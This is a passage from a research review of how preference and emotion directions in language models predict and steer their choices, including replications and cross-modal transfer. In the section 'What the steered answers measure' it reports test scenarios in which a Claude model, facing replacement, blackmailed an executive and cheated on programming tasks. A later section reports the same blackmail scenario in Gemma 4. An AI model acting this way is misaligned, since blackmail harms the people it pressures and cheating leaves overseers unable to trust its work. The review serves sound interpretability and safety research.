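The Qwen result is the worrying one for auditors, because they can't assume that a probe fitted before training would reveal whether the training had given the model a preference for harm.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma with opposite pushes on the words of the two tasks. At layer 23 and a strength of 6% of the usual activation length, the model chose the task with the positive push about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. These figures are one result counted from each task in turn, because the intervention always pushes one task up and the other down. Random directions of the same length had no effect.

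The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so it also holds when the model clearly prefers one task. It also appeared under all six other personas, with the average share rising from about 5% to 95%. Pushing only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, most of this smaller effect came from pushing a task down, probably because the model already rates ordinary requests highly, leaving little room to push them up.

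The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing results from the 150 test pairs, and 38 of those pairs included a task they had also used to choose the layer. Both problems make the headline figure slightly optimistic, but they can't explain an effect this large.

The effect was much weaker in the earlier report, where the same kind of steering at layer 31 shifted the probability of choosing a task by only about 17%, in 300 pairs where the model didn't always choose the same task. The steering was half as strong, at 3% of the activation length, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because the effect at that layer peaked at 3%. The choice of pairs may have contributed. The model seemed undecided on some pairs only because it always picked whichever task came first, and that tendency may be hard to change by altering how the model values the tasks.

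The change of layer probably mattered most, because steering mainly works in layers 17 to 26 and layer 31 is outside that range. Gilg and colleagues later found the range by testing 20 layers at a single strength, each time adding the direction fitted at that layer.

Another experiment suggests why the range ends at layer 26. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activation at the token that ends the user's message from one run into the other. If that token already holds the choice, the copy should make the model switch its choice. Copying at a single layer almost never caused a switch up to layer 24. It caused one more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34, but had almost no effect from layer 35 onward.

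So the model seems to evaluate each task at the words that describe it, collect the result at the end of the message by about layer 28, and finish using it by about layer 35. Steering a task's words at layer 31 comes after much of this information has moved to the end of the message. This would also explain why the probe, which reads the end of the message, works best at a later layer than steering does.

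The copied activation holds more than a position such as "the second task". In a smaller follow-up, copying it changed the choice 84% of the time when the prompts contained the same tasks, and 75% when the researchers also relabelled the tasks from letters to numbers. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the choice changed 31% of the time. Most of the effect therefore depends on the preferred task being one of the options.

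One difficulty for the argument is that its evidence comes from different layers. The reversal under the evil persona and the transfer between personas were both found with the probe at layer 32, but the steering uses the direction fitted at layer 23. Directions fitted at different layers agree closely only from about layer 26 onwards, so the steering direction is related to the one that passes the tests of valuation but is not the same. Repeating the persona tests at layer 23 would show whether the steering direction also passes them.

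Although the direction can be used to steer Gemma's choices, the model doesn't need it to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction's component from the activations at every token, the model's usual choice stayed the same in 98–99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. They attribute this to the model spreading the computation over many other directions, some of which a random removal disturbs. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that adding a random direction does nothing, although the steering test counts only shifts towards one particular task, while the removal test counts any change.

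When Gilg and colleagues steered Qwen along the probe's direction, at six layers and on ten pairs of tasks, the probability of a choice moved by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering at the best of these layers, up to twice the activation's length, moved it by no more than 0.17. Yet the probe at that layer predicted Qwen's preferences better than the layer 23 probe predicted Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering with a single direction tends to work poorly on such models. That may be the cause, but ten pairs are too few to establish it. Gilg and colleagues make the causal claim only for Gemma.

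### Liking a task or fitting the part

Adding the direction made Gemma's free-form answers more evil under the evil persona. When asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma declined to play the persona without steering, but with steering it relished other people's suffering. Under the default Assistant, the same steering left ratings of evilness at the bottom of the scale. The direction therefore seems to make Gemma obey the persona prompt, whatever the prompt asks for. Such a direction could track a persona's choices without representing any preference.

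Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can also make a persona act against its prompt. Given one harmful and one harmless task, the evil persona picks the harmless one when they apply the positive push to it. If the direction encoded obedience, the persona should have picked the harmful task regardless of which task received the push. They also moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation, and steering still moved choices between about 10% and 90%. They had trained the original probe on activations with no persona prompt.

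These answers address the narrow version of the objection well, but they don't rule out a broader one. The direction may mark a task as the right thing to do given everything in the conversation. Adding it to the words of a harmless task would then mark that task as the one to carry out, and the evil persona would comply. Gilg and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on following instructions or on how much a task stands out.

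A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raised the related possibility that the probe detects whatever is likely to appear in the answer. The reply was that the probe uses activations from prompts that contain a single task and no choice. But each of those prompts is a request, so the activations could still reflect how readily the model will carry it out.

Work on truth gives the broader version some support. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) also studied Gemma-3-27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to simple science questions, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. Incorrect answers then scored higher on this direction than correct ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in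 the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such directions may track the behaviour the model treats as correct, which in ordinary conversations happens to be truthful or ethical.

The preference probe behaves similarly. It scores true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, although it was not fitted to truth. Under a prompt that made Gemma a compulsive liar, the gap reversed to about −1.8. The probe could be tracking a preference for truth that becomes a preference for falsehood, or it could be tracking whatever suits the current role.

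Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap between good and true in Qwen2.5-14B. They asked the model to support or oppose 175 statements about values and took the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a separate direction for whether claims about alphabetical order were true. Steering with the value direction changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but did not significantly affect choices between words such as "apple" and "banana".

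Lu and colleagues conclude that the model uses one axis for both kinds of judgement. But both tasks have the model agree or disagree with a statement, so some of the overlap may come from the "yes" or "no" it is about to give. Gilg and colleagues fitted the preference probe to prompts that ask for no verdict, so its overlap with truth, though smaller, is harder to attribute to an upcoming answer.

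To address a similar ambiguity, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the data used to find their direction, so that it had to separate true from false whichever answer the model was supposed to give. During a conversation about the model's consciousness, the direction still reversed for questions on that topic, while general science questions kept roughly their original scores. The equivalent test for preferences would be to ask Gemma to choose the task it likes less. A direction for liking should still give the preferred task the higher score, while a direction for the right thing to do should give the other task the higher score.

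The answer matters for AI welfare because several theories hold that a being can have interests only if it represents things as good or bad for it and acts on those representations. Finding an evaluative representation in Gemma would satisfy that one condition but would not show that the model feels anything, since these experiments measure choices and not experience.

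## Comparing correlation with causal effect: emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Zhu et al. and Gilg et al. fitted their directions to a model's choices, which gave those directions an advantage in predicting choices. Researchers can instead find directions without using choices, and then compare them with the model's choices. They can do this for many directions at once and test whether the directions that correlate best with preference also change it most.

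In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared correlation with causal effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using emotion concepts such as "blissful" and "hostile". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the study, and two replications describe its method in more detail. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the analysis of the emotion vectors on Gemma 2 27B. Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

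### Building vectors from stories

Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, 205,200 in all, without naming the emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. If *m*ₑ is the average over all 1,200 stories for one emotion and *m̄* is the average over all emotions, the vector for that emotion is

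*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m̄*

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as narrative style. It works like a mean difference in which the other emotions are the opposite class.

The vectors could still pick up things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which these varied most, taking enough of them to cover half the variance. They then removed each such direction *u* from every emotion vector:

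*v′* = *v* − (*u·v*) *u*

In Gemma, Hollowell found that this step removed 18% of the variance in the vectors.

The finished vectors respond to more than emotional words. Anthropic reports that when a user says they have taken Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the stated dose rises to a dangerous level.

### From correlation to steering

The preference experiment used 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people. Claude chose between every two activities in both orders, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 questions. The researchers compared the model's logits (scores that determine token probabilities) for "A" and "B" and condensed the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the standard Elo scale,

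P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*B − *E*A)/400))

where *E* is an activity's score. Elo scores therefore do the same job as Thurstonian utility scores, with a slightly different curve. Claude's ranged from about 500 to 3,000.

The researchers then measured how strongly each emotion vector was activated on the words describing each activity. Across the 64 activities, activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

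For the causal test, the researchers steered on the words of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. The steering strength was 0.5, or half the usual length of the activations. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. An activity rated 212 points above another would be chosen over it 77% of the time, and one rated 303 points below would be chosen 15% of the time.

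Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this comparison with 35 emotion vectors. The vectors' correlations with preference were themselves correlated with their steering effects at *r* = 0.85, and so account for about 72% of the variance in those effects. The vectors had not been fitted to choices, so this is stronger evidence than a single direction that both predicts and steers choices.

### Thirty-five vectors, one main axis

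The 35 points are not 35 independent tests, because the emotion vectors have a lot in common. The axis along which Claude's 171 vectors differ most accounts for about 27% of their variance. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, positions on this axis correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is.

Suppose each vector consists of some amount *a* of a shared valence direction *g*, plus a remainder *r*:

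*v* = *a·g* + *r*

Suppose also that small pushes have roughly linear effects, and that *s* is the direction in which activations must move to make an activity more attractive. The steering effect is then proportional to

*v·s* = *a* (*g·s*) + *r·s*

If the remainders matter little for preference, both the correlation and the steering effect depend on *a*, and all 35 points fall near one line. The sign of *g·s* alone determines whether that line slopes up or down. The experiment would then have established one causal fact, that pushing towards good makes Claude choose an activity more often, and repeated the test with 35 vectors containing different amounts of the same component.

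Most of the variance among the vectors lies outside the main axis, so this account may be incomplete. Researchers could test it by removing *g* from every vector and checking whether the remaining correlations still predict the remaining effects.

The choice of vectors also raises *r*, because Sofroniew and colleagues picked the 35 to cover a wide range, from strong negative to strong positive correlations. That is a sensible way to estimate a slope, but with the same slope and scatter around the line, vectors spread over half the range would give an *r* of about 0.63.

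Similar caution applies to the correlations of 0.71 and −0.74, because a vector that only separated harmful from harmless activities could also correlate well with preference. Computing the correlations within each category would help rule this out. Anthropic also describes the vectors as mostly "local": they encode the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text and do not persistently track Claude's own state. The "blissful" vector may therefore be active because the description of an activity is pleasant.

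### What the steered answers measure

Anthropic calls the outcome "self-reported preferences". The term is accurate because the model only answers a question about what it would prefer, and its answer has no consequences.

Other experiments in the study did measure actions. In a set of test scenarios, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. The effect of steering evidently does not stay linear as its strength increases. Moderate steering with "angry" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company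 and so lost its leverage.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more superficial explanation for effects of this kind. It found that words typical of refusing and words typical of complying have different emotional associations, so steering along an emotional axis can make refusals more or less likely just by changing the probabilities of those words. This can't directly explain the preference result, because there the steering is applied to the description of an activity and the model answers with a letter.

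A bigger concern there is that steering may change what the model takes the activity to be. A strength of 0.5 is about eight times the largest push that Gilg and colleagues used for their main result. Steering towards negative emotions may also do more damage than steering towards positive ones. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters gave text steered towards joy an average of 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, and text steered towards anger 2.43. Much of the angry text collapsed into profanity. Those experiments steered the model while it was writing, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they are a reason not to read the gap between −303 and +212 as evidence that hostility matters more to Claude than bliss.

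In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) avoid the problem by using options with no content to misread. Their models visited each of two places, with labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times and wrote a few sentences about every visit. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a vector for positive or negative states only over the turns about one zone. They switched steering off before the model chose where to continue. The words were identical in every condition, so any effect had to come through the model's stored computations on the earlier text.

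More positive steering made models more likely to choose the steered zone, and random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. The result was robust in five of seven open-weight models. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, although Gilg and colleagues could steer its choices with a direction fitted to those choices.

The effect was also about as large when the text described another person's visit, and it appeared in the model's predictions of what a third person would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the valence as a property of the zone that anyone choosing could take into account, rather than as a memory of how its own visit felt.

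### Llama 3.1 8B: the correlation without the effect

Hong repeated the whole procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, with 171 emotions, 205,200 new stories and the same 64 activities. The correlations nearly matched Claude's, but the steering effects did not. "Content" replaces "blissful" here because Hong did not steer with a "blissful" vector.

| Model and vector | Correlation with preference | Average Elo change from steering |
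|---|---|---|
| Claude, "blissful" | 0.71 | +212 |
| Llama, "content" | 0.70 | −4.6 |
| Claude, "hostile" | −0.74 | −303 |
| Llama, "hostile" | −0.71 | +0.7 |

Across 35 vectors, the correlation between preference correlation and steering effect was −0.962, and only three vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. The size of this coefficient is weaker evidence for a robust causal structure with an inverted sign than Hong takes it to be. A correlation coefficient does not measure the size of the effects, and a gap of 4.6 Elo points moves an even choice by less than one percentage point. Hong also selected the 35 vectors with the strongest correlations, positive or negative, so the vectors form two separate clusters, and a small difference in steering effect between them is enough to produce a coefficient near −1. The shared-axis account predicts this pattern if *g·s* is slightly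 negative.

Hong attributes the inversion to safety training. On this account, positive steering raises Llama's preference for helpful activities but lowers its preference for harmful ones so much that the net effect is negative. An earlier run, which used four categories of activity instead of eight and left out the unsafe and misaligned ones, gave the expected sign. But its effect for "grateful" was only +0.5 points, compared with −4.5 in the full run, and Hong reports no results for random directions to show whether differences that small are meaningful.

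The explanation for the small effects is also incomplete. Hong says that Llama's Elo scores span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but that figure compares category averages for Llama with individual activities for Claude. When individual activities are used for both models, the ratio is closer to two. But the effects shrank by a factor of 46 for the positive vector and more than 400 for the negative one. Hong adds that Llama's preferences are weak, so a push barely changes its probabilities. However, the curve that turns logits into probabilities is steepest near an even choice, so weak preferences should be the easiest to move.

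The choice of layer may matter more. Hong steered only at layer 21 of 32, whereas the original study steered across a range of middle layers. Layer 21 may be too late, as layer 31 largely was when Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma. Berg and Kaiser steered the same Llama model at layer 16 and found an effect on choice in the expected direction. Their task was different, but their result makes it unlikely that positive valence generally makes Llama less likely to choose an option. Repeating Hong's experiment at several earlier layers, with random vectors for comparison, would directly test whether the layer matters.

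### Gemma 4 31B: the same axis, a different test

*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a reproduction on Gemma 4 31B, compressed to 4-bit precision to run on a consumer graphics card. Another Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, wrote 171,000 stories. Valence was again the main axis and accounted for 32–39% of the variance at each of the 11 layers tested. The second axis separated hostile emotions from tranquil ones, whereas Claude's second axis roughly followed arousal, the intensity of an emotion.

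The valence axis is the best-replicated part of the Anthropic study. Hollowell found it in Gemma 2 27B, where it correlated with human ratings at 0.72, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. But the axis is weak evidence about preferences, because a model can arrange emotion words from good to bad without using that arrangement to choose anything. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 even in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed the text.

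The Gemma 4 reproduction tested steering only in a blackmail scenario, with 100 trials per condition, and did not repeat the preference experiment. The model used blackmail in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. The order is as expected, but the largest gap, nine points, is only about 1.9 standard errors, and the experiment had no random vectors as a control. The write-up says that the spread demonstrates causal influence, but these results are too weak to support that claim. The high rate without steering also left little room for an increase.

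### When correlation predicts steering

Work on other concepts gives the Claude result some support. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how easily a linear method could read each of 24 families of concepts from a model's activations. The scores predicted how far steering changed the probability of the target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Including concepts that can be neither read nor steered inflates such correlations, but in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the correlation stayed at 0.83 or higher without them.

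A direction can have a weak but real correlation with a behaviour and no causal effect on it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports tests of removing a direction associated with models giving in and changing their answers. Where the direction's probe scored 0.778, removing it cut the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Where probes scored 0.632 and 0.710, removal had no effect, even though the weaker probe was clearly better than chance. Three cases can't establish a threshold, but they show why statistical significance is a poor guide to causal effect.

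These findings are compatible with those of Sadeghi and Becker, who found that the best direction for reading a concept was almost never the best for steering it. Sofroniew and colleagues built all their vectors in the same way and compared different emotions, while Sadeghi and Becker kept the concept fixed and varied how they built the direction. So a correlation can help to predict which of several similarly built vectors will change a choice, but choosing the method of building vectors that gives the highest correlation can make steering worse. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) narrowed the gap between reading and steering by restricting probes to directions with a large influence on later computation. The typical steering effect rose by 118% in Gemma and 17% in Llama, and the probes detected the concepts nearly as well as before.

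<!-- Note to the editor: this section does not draw on page S9, the Anthropic paper itself. The researcher's note says that the tool refused the paper ("not to be used", do not seek it elsewhere) and asks for a decision, and I found none. The account of the study comes from S5, S10 and S15, plus two details from your brief (the 4,032 pairs and how the 35 vectors were selected). The paper's appendix on how steering changes the model's understanding of the options, which the brief asks for, is therefore missing; S4 and S8 cover that question instead. If you clear S9, the appendix can go in under "What the steered answers measure". -->

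## Testing the link across images, text and different models

The emotion vectors in Claude and the directions for risk and task preferences all came from text. If such a direction represents how favourable an option is, it should also work when the model sees a picture of the option, and other models may have a counterpart to it. There would be no reason to expect either if the direction represented something about wording.

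Much of the research on this question compares how two systems arrange the same items, which can show only a correlation. Some recent experiments go further by taking a direction from one modality (a type of data, such as text or images) or model and using it to steer behaviour in another.

### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares two systems without matching up their coordinates. The researcher gives both systems the same items, calculates the distance between each pair of items within each system, and correlates the two lists of distances. For example, if one model places four tasks along a line at positions 0, 1, 4 and 6, and another places them at 0, 2, 3 and 7, each list contains six distances, one for each pair of tasks.

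| Pair of tasks | Distance in model 1 | Distance in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 3 |
| A and D | 6 | 7 |
| B and C | 3 | 1 |
| B and D | 5 | 5 |
| C and D | 2 | 4 |

The usual score is the rank correlation. Ranking the distances within each column and adding up the squared differences in rank gives 10, so the correlation over the six pairs is

1 − (6 · 10) / (6 · 35) = 0.71

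If we place model 1's tasks in a plane, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0), and rotate the plane by 90 degrees, the tasks move to (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 4) and (0, 6). The distances between them stay the same, and so does the score. Before the rotation, a steering vector along (1, 0) pushed a task from A's end of the line towards D's. After the rotation, the same vector pushes every task off the line. A high score therefore doesn't identify which direction a system uses.

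Reversing the line also preserves every distance. If the positions are utility scores, D scores highest in model 1 and A scores highest in the reversed model. The two models would have a perfect similarity score of 1 but make opposite choices between any two options.

Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can predict human sensory judgements in six modalities. They compared the models' answers about how similar two stimuli were with people's answers, and did not examine the models' activations. In 2023, Sucholutsky and colleagues proposed a framework that separates measuring the alignment of two systems from bridging them, which means mapping both into a common space. A table of distances only measures alignment, so it is not enough for moving a steering vector between models with different coordinates, which requires bridging them.

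### Do vision and language models converge?

Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as neural networks grow, their representations become more similar, even between a network trained on images and one trained on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because they thought the representations were converging on a statistical model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence came from the way researchers calculate similarity.

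One problem is width, the number of coordinates in an activation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score, depends on the covariances between the coordinates of one model and those of the other. For two unrelated representations with *d*₁ and *d*₂ standardised coordinates, measured on *n* items, the expected sum of the squared covariances is

*d*₁ · *d*₂ / (*n* − 1)

This is never zero, and it grows with the width of the models. Some models in the comparison had eight times as many coordinates as there were items. Depth is the other problem, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 32-layer models give 1,024.

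Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairing of images and captions many times and repeating the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold *t* at the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, then rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or to zero if *s* was below *t*. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

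They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement on this measure is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are.

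So more capable models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but there is little evidence that they agree on how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models agree on which items are close, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) says the dispute arises because the original hypothesis claims agreement by a very strict criterion, but its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the loosest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects that even a real correlation may be spurious unless something determines what the representations are about, and recommends studying how systems use them in tasks.

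Shared neighbourhoods are weak evidence that a steering vector from one model will work in another. Every item can have the same neighbours in both models while the displacement from "disliked" to "liked" differs, so the vector has to be tested in the second model.

### Steering images with vectors from text

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion), three models that each generate text and images with the same weights. Many other systems use separate networks for the two. These three models build an image one token at a time, as they build a sentence, so a researcher can add the same vector to a model's activations while it generates either.

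The study covered eight concepts, each with two poles, such as happy and sad. For every concept, Zeng and colleagues made 100 pairs of inputs that differed as little as possible. A text pair might be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and they took the activation at the last word. For an image pair, they used an image editor to change one picture towards each pole while keeping the pose and background. They then averaged the activations over each image's tokens. The steering vector was the mean difference between the activations for the two poles, scaled to length one.

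The researchers then steered the models on 20 neutral prompts per concept, at a range of strengths. Another language model compared each steered output with the unsteered one, both unlabelled, and picked the one that showed more of the concept. The score, between 0 and 1, is the share of correct picks averaged over the strengths. Recovery is the transferred vector's score divided by the score of a vector from the same modality as the output.

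In the middle layers of UniAR, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text. The table averages recovery over all three models and over early, middle and late layers.

| Concept | Text vector steering images | Image vector steering text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth (near or far) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
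| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did, giving recovery values above 1. But the image vectors in those two models were poor, scoring 0.44 and 0.43 on images compared with 0.83 in UniAR, and dividing by a small number makes recovery look high. Recovery also doesn't compare vectors at equal strength. Transferred vectors needed larger pushes, and each setting had its own range of strengths, which ended just past the point where the output broke down.

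The judge agreed with human raters only moderately well (a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The near-zero results for left and right suggest that it answered "tie" when it saw no difference. If it had always guessed between the two outputs instead, it would have been right half the time, and a score of 0.44 would be meaningless.

Earlier in 2026, Wang and Li found a much sharper asymmetry. According to Zeng and colleagues, text vectors in that study transferred well to image generation, but image vectors steered text poorly. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating language and images, and they tested closed-form answers to questions instead of free text. They also built their image vectors from minimal text inputs. Any of these differences could explain why their asymmetry was sharper. Image vectors still did not recover more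 than text vectors for any concept in the table, which is a milder form of the same asymmetry.

Related evidence suggests that architecture matters. Kang and colleagues (2026) trained models on either understanding or generating images and checked whether the other skill improved. It improved consistently in models with fully shared weights and a single visual encoder (the part that turns an image into input for the model), but little or not at all in loosely coupled models. Of the three models in the steering study, only UniAR uses image tokens from an encoder aligned with language, and it is also the model in which image vectors steered text most widely.

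Zeng and colleagues also tested concepts that belong to one modality. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language made people's clothes in UniAR's images more formal. A vector for low image resolution made its text shorter and added the word "blurry" and expressions of confusion. A vector for French rather than English added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters to the images, and unintentionally made people look more feminine.

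These effects show that a vector can carry a loose cluster of associations from one modality to the other, so transfer is weaker evidence that a vector represents one well-defined thing. For example, a preference vector could change which picture the model chooses because the model associates liking with bright colours.

The vectors pointed in only partly similar directions. In UniAR's middle layers, the happy–sad vectors from text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Yet the average happy image was over ten times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. Text and images evidently occupy separate regions of the activation space, but the shift between happy and sad is partly the same in both.

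Higher cosines were only weakly associated with better recovery. Over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation was 0.38 and the ordinary correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. In Emu3.5, text vectors steered the model's images even though the cosines were close to zero for every concept except colour.

### Emotion vectors from stories and faces

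In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in models that read images but write only text. They used Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters, and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They built emotion vectors from stories and, separately, from images, using a method similar to the one Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude. The images included photographs of faces from the AffectNet and RAF-DB datasets.

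For the steering test, Xing and colleagues gave the model a face it could normally classify and had it complete "They feel". About two-thirds of the way through the network, they added an emotion vector to every image token, scaled to half the usual length of an activation. They then measured the change in the log-probability of the matching emotion word. The text vectors below came from stories that Qwen3-VL wrote, and were added without adjustment.

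| Model | Faces | Cosine of text and image vectors | Effect of text vector | Effect of image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | AffectNet | 0.25 | +4.77 | +4.96 |
| Qwen3-VL | RAF-DB | 0.24 | +6.07 | +5.34 |
| InternVL3.5 | AffectNet | 0.24 | +1.88 | +2.19 |
| InternVL3.5 | RAF-DB | 0.23 | +2.40 | +1.88 |
| Ministral-3 | AffectNet | 0.20 | +1.20 | +1.29 |
| Ministral-3 | RAF-DB | 0.19 | +1.33 | +1.25 |

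An increase of 4.77 in log-probability makes the emotion word about 118 times as likely. On AffectNet, the text vectors had 86–96% of the image vectors' effect, and on RAF-DB their effect was larger than the image vectors' in all three models. The other five emotions became less likely on average. In Qwen3-VL, random vectors of the same length changed the log-probability by at most about 0.3.

The RAF-DB rows are the most informative because the correlational measures suggested that transfer would be worse there. Xing and colleagues measured correspondence by finding the rotation that best matched five of the text vectors to their image counterparts, applying it to the text vector for the sixth emotion, and computing the cosine between the result and the sixth image vector. For the stories in the table, the average cosine was 0.40 to 0.43 with AffectNet and 0.16 to 0.20 with RAF-DB. The RAF-DB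 vectors arrange the emotions unusually, with disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. Yet the text vectors steered better relative to the image vectors with RAF-DB than with AffectNet. One possible reason is that the RAF-DB vectors are worse, since they came from at most 500 photographs per emotion, compared with 3,000 for AffectNet.

Holding out the sixth emotion matters because activations have thousands of coordinates, so a rotation can bring almost any six vectors close to any other six. When the rotation was fitted to all six pairs, the cosine was at least 0.89 for real vectors, but it also reached 0.86 when random vectors replaced the image vectors.

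The choice of stimuli also changed the arrangement of the emotions more than the choice of model did. For the 15 distances between the six emotions, the median rank correlation was 0.95 between different models with the same stimuli, and 0.66 between different stimuli in the same model. Two models may therefore get a high similarity score in large part because the researchers showed both the same pictures.

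Because the measured answer is an emotion word, a vector could succeed by making that word more likely without changing how the model reads the face. Xing and colleagues found that the vectors do favour such words when passed directly through the model's output layer. Other checks make it less likely that this is their only effect. Steering in Qwen3-VL changed the predicted emotion on 47% of RAF-DB images but the predicted gender on only 2%. Anger and fear vectors also moved a separate judgement from "safe" towards "dangerous", although those words have emotional associations too.

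Removing the space spanned by the six vectors also impaired emotion recognition much more than removing a random space of the same size. Gilg and colleagues found no similar effect on task preferences. Gemma kept making its usual choices when they removed their direction. This test therefore gives better evidence that a model normally uses such directions to read emotions in faces than to choose tasks.

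### Moving directions between models

Different models use different coordinates for their activations, so a vector copied directly from one to another usually does nothing. Emotion vectors copied from Ministral-3 into Qwen3-VL had a cosine similarity of about zero with Qwen3-VL's own and almost no effect. To translate between the models, Xing and colleagues showed both the same 3,000 images and found the rotation that best mapped one model's activations onto the other's. They fitted the rotation without using emotion vectors or emotion labels.

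| Images used to fit the rotation | Cosine with Qwen3-VL's own vectors | Effect on AffectNet faces |
|---|---|---|
| None (copied directly) | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Everyday images from ImageNet | 0.47 | +3.33 |
| Faces with neutral expressions | 0.70 | +4.11 |

The rotated vectors had 67% and 83% of the effect of Qwen3-VL's own vectors, which was +4.96. A rotation fitted on images also worked for vectors from stories, with effects of around +3. Vectors from InternVL3.5 worked without rotation, probably because its language component is based on Qwen3. Success between those two models is therefore weak evidence about whether independently trained models share anything.

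For language models, Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors, which need different treatment. Suppose model B represents everything as model A does, except that its first coordinate is twice as large. A push of (1, 1) in A corresponds to (2, 1) in B. But a probe with weights (1, 1) in A needs weights (0.5, 1) in B to give the same score, because the larger coordinate has to count for less. In general, if *M* maps activations from A to B and *N* maps them from B to A, then

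steering vector in B = *M* · (steering vector in A)

probe in B = *N*ᵀ · (probe in A)

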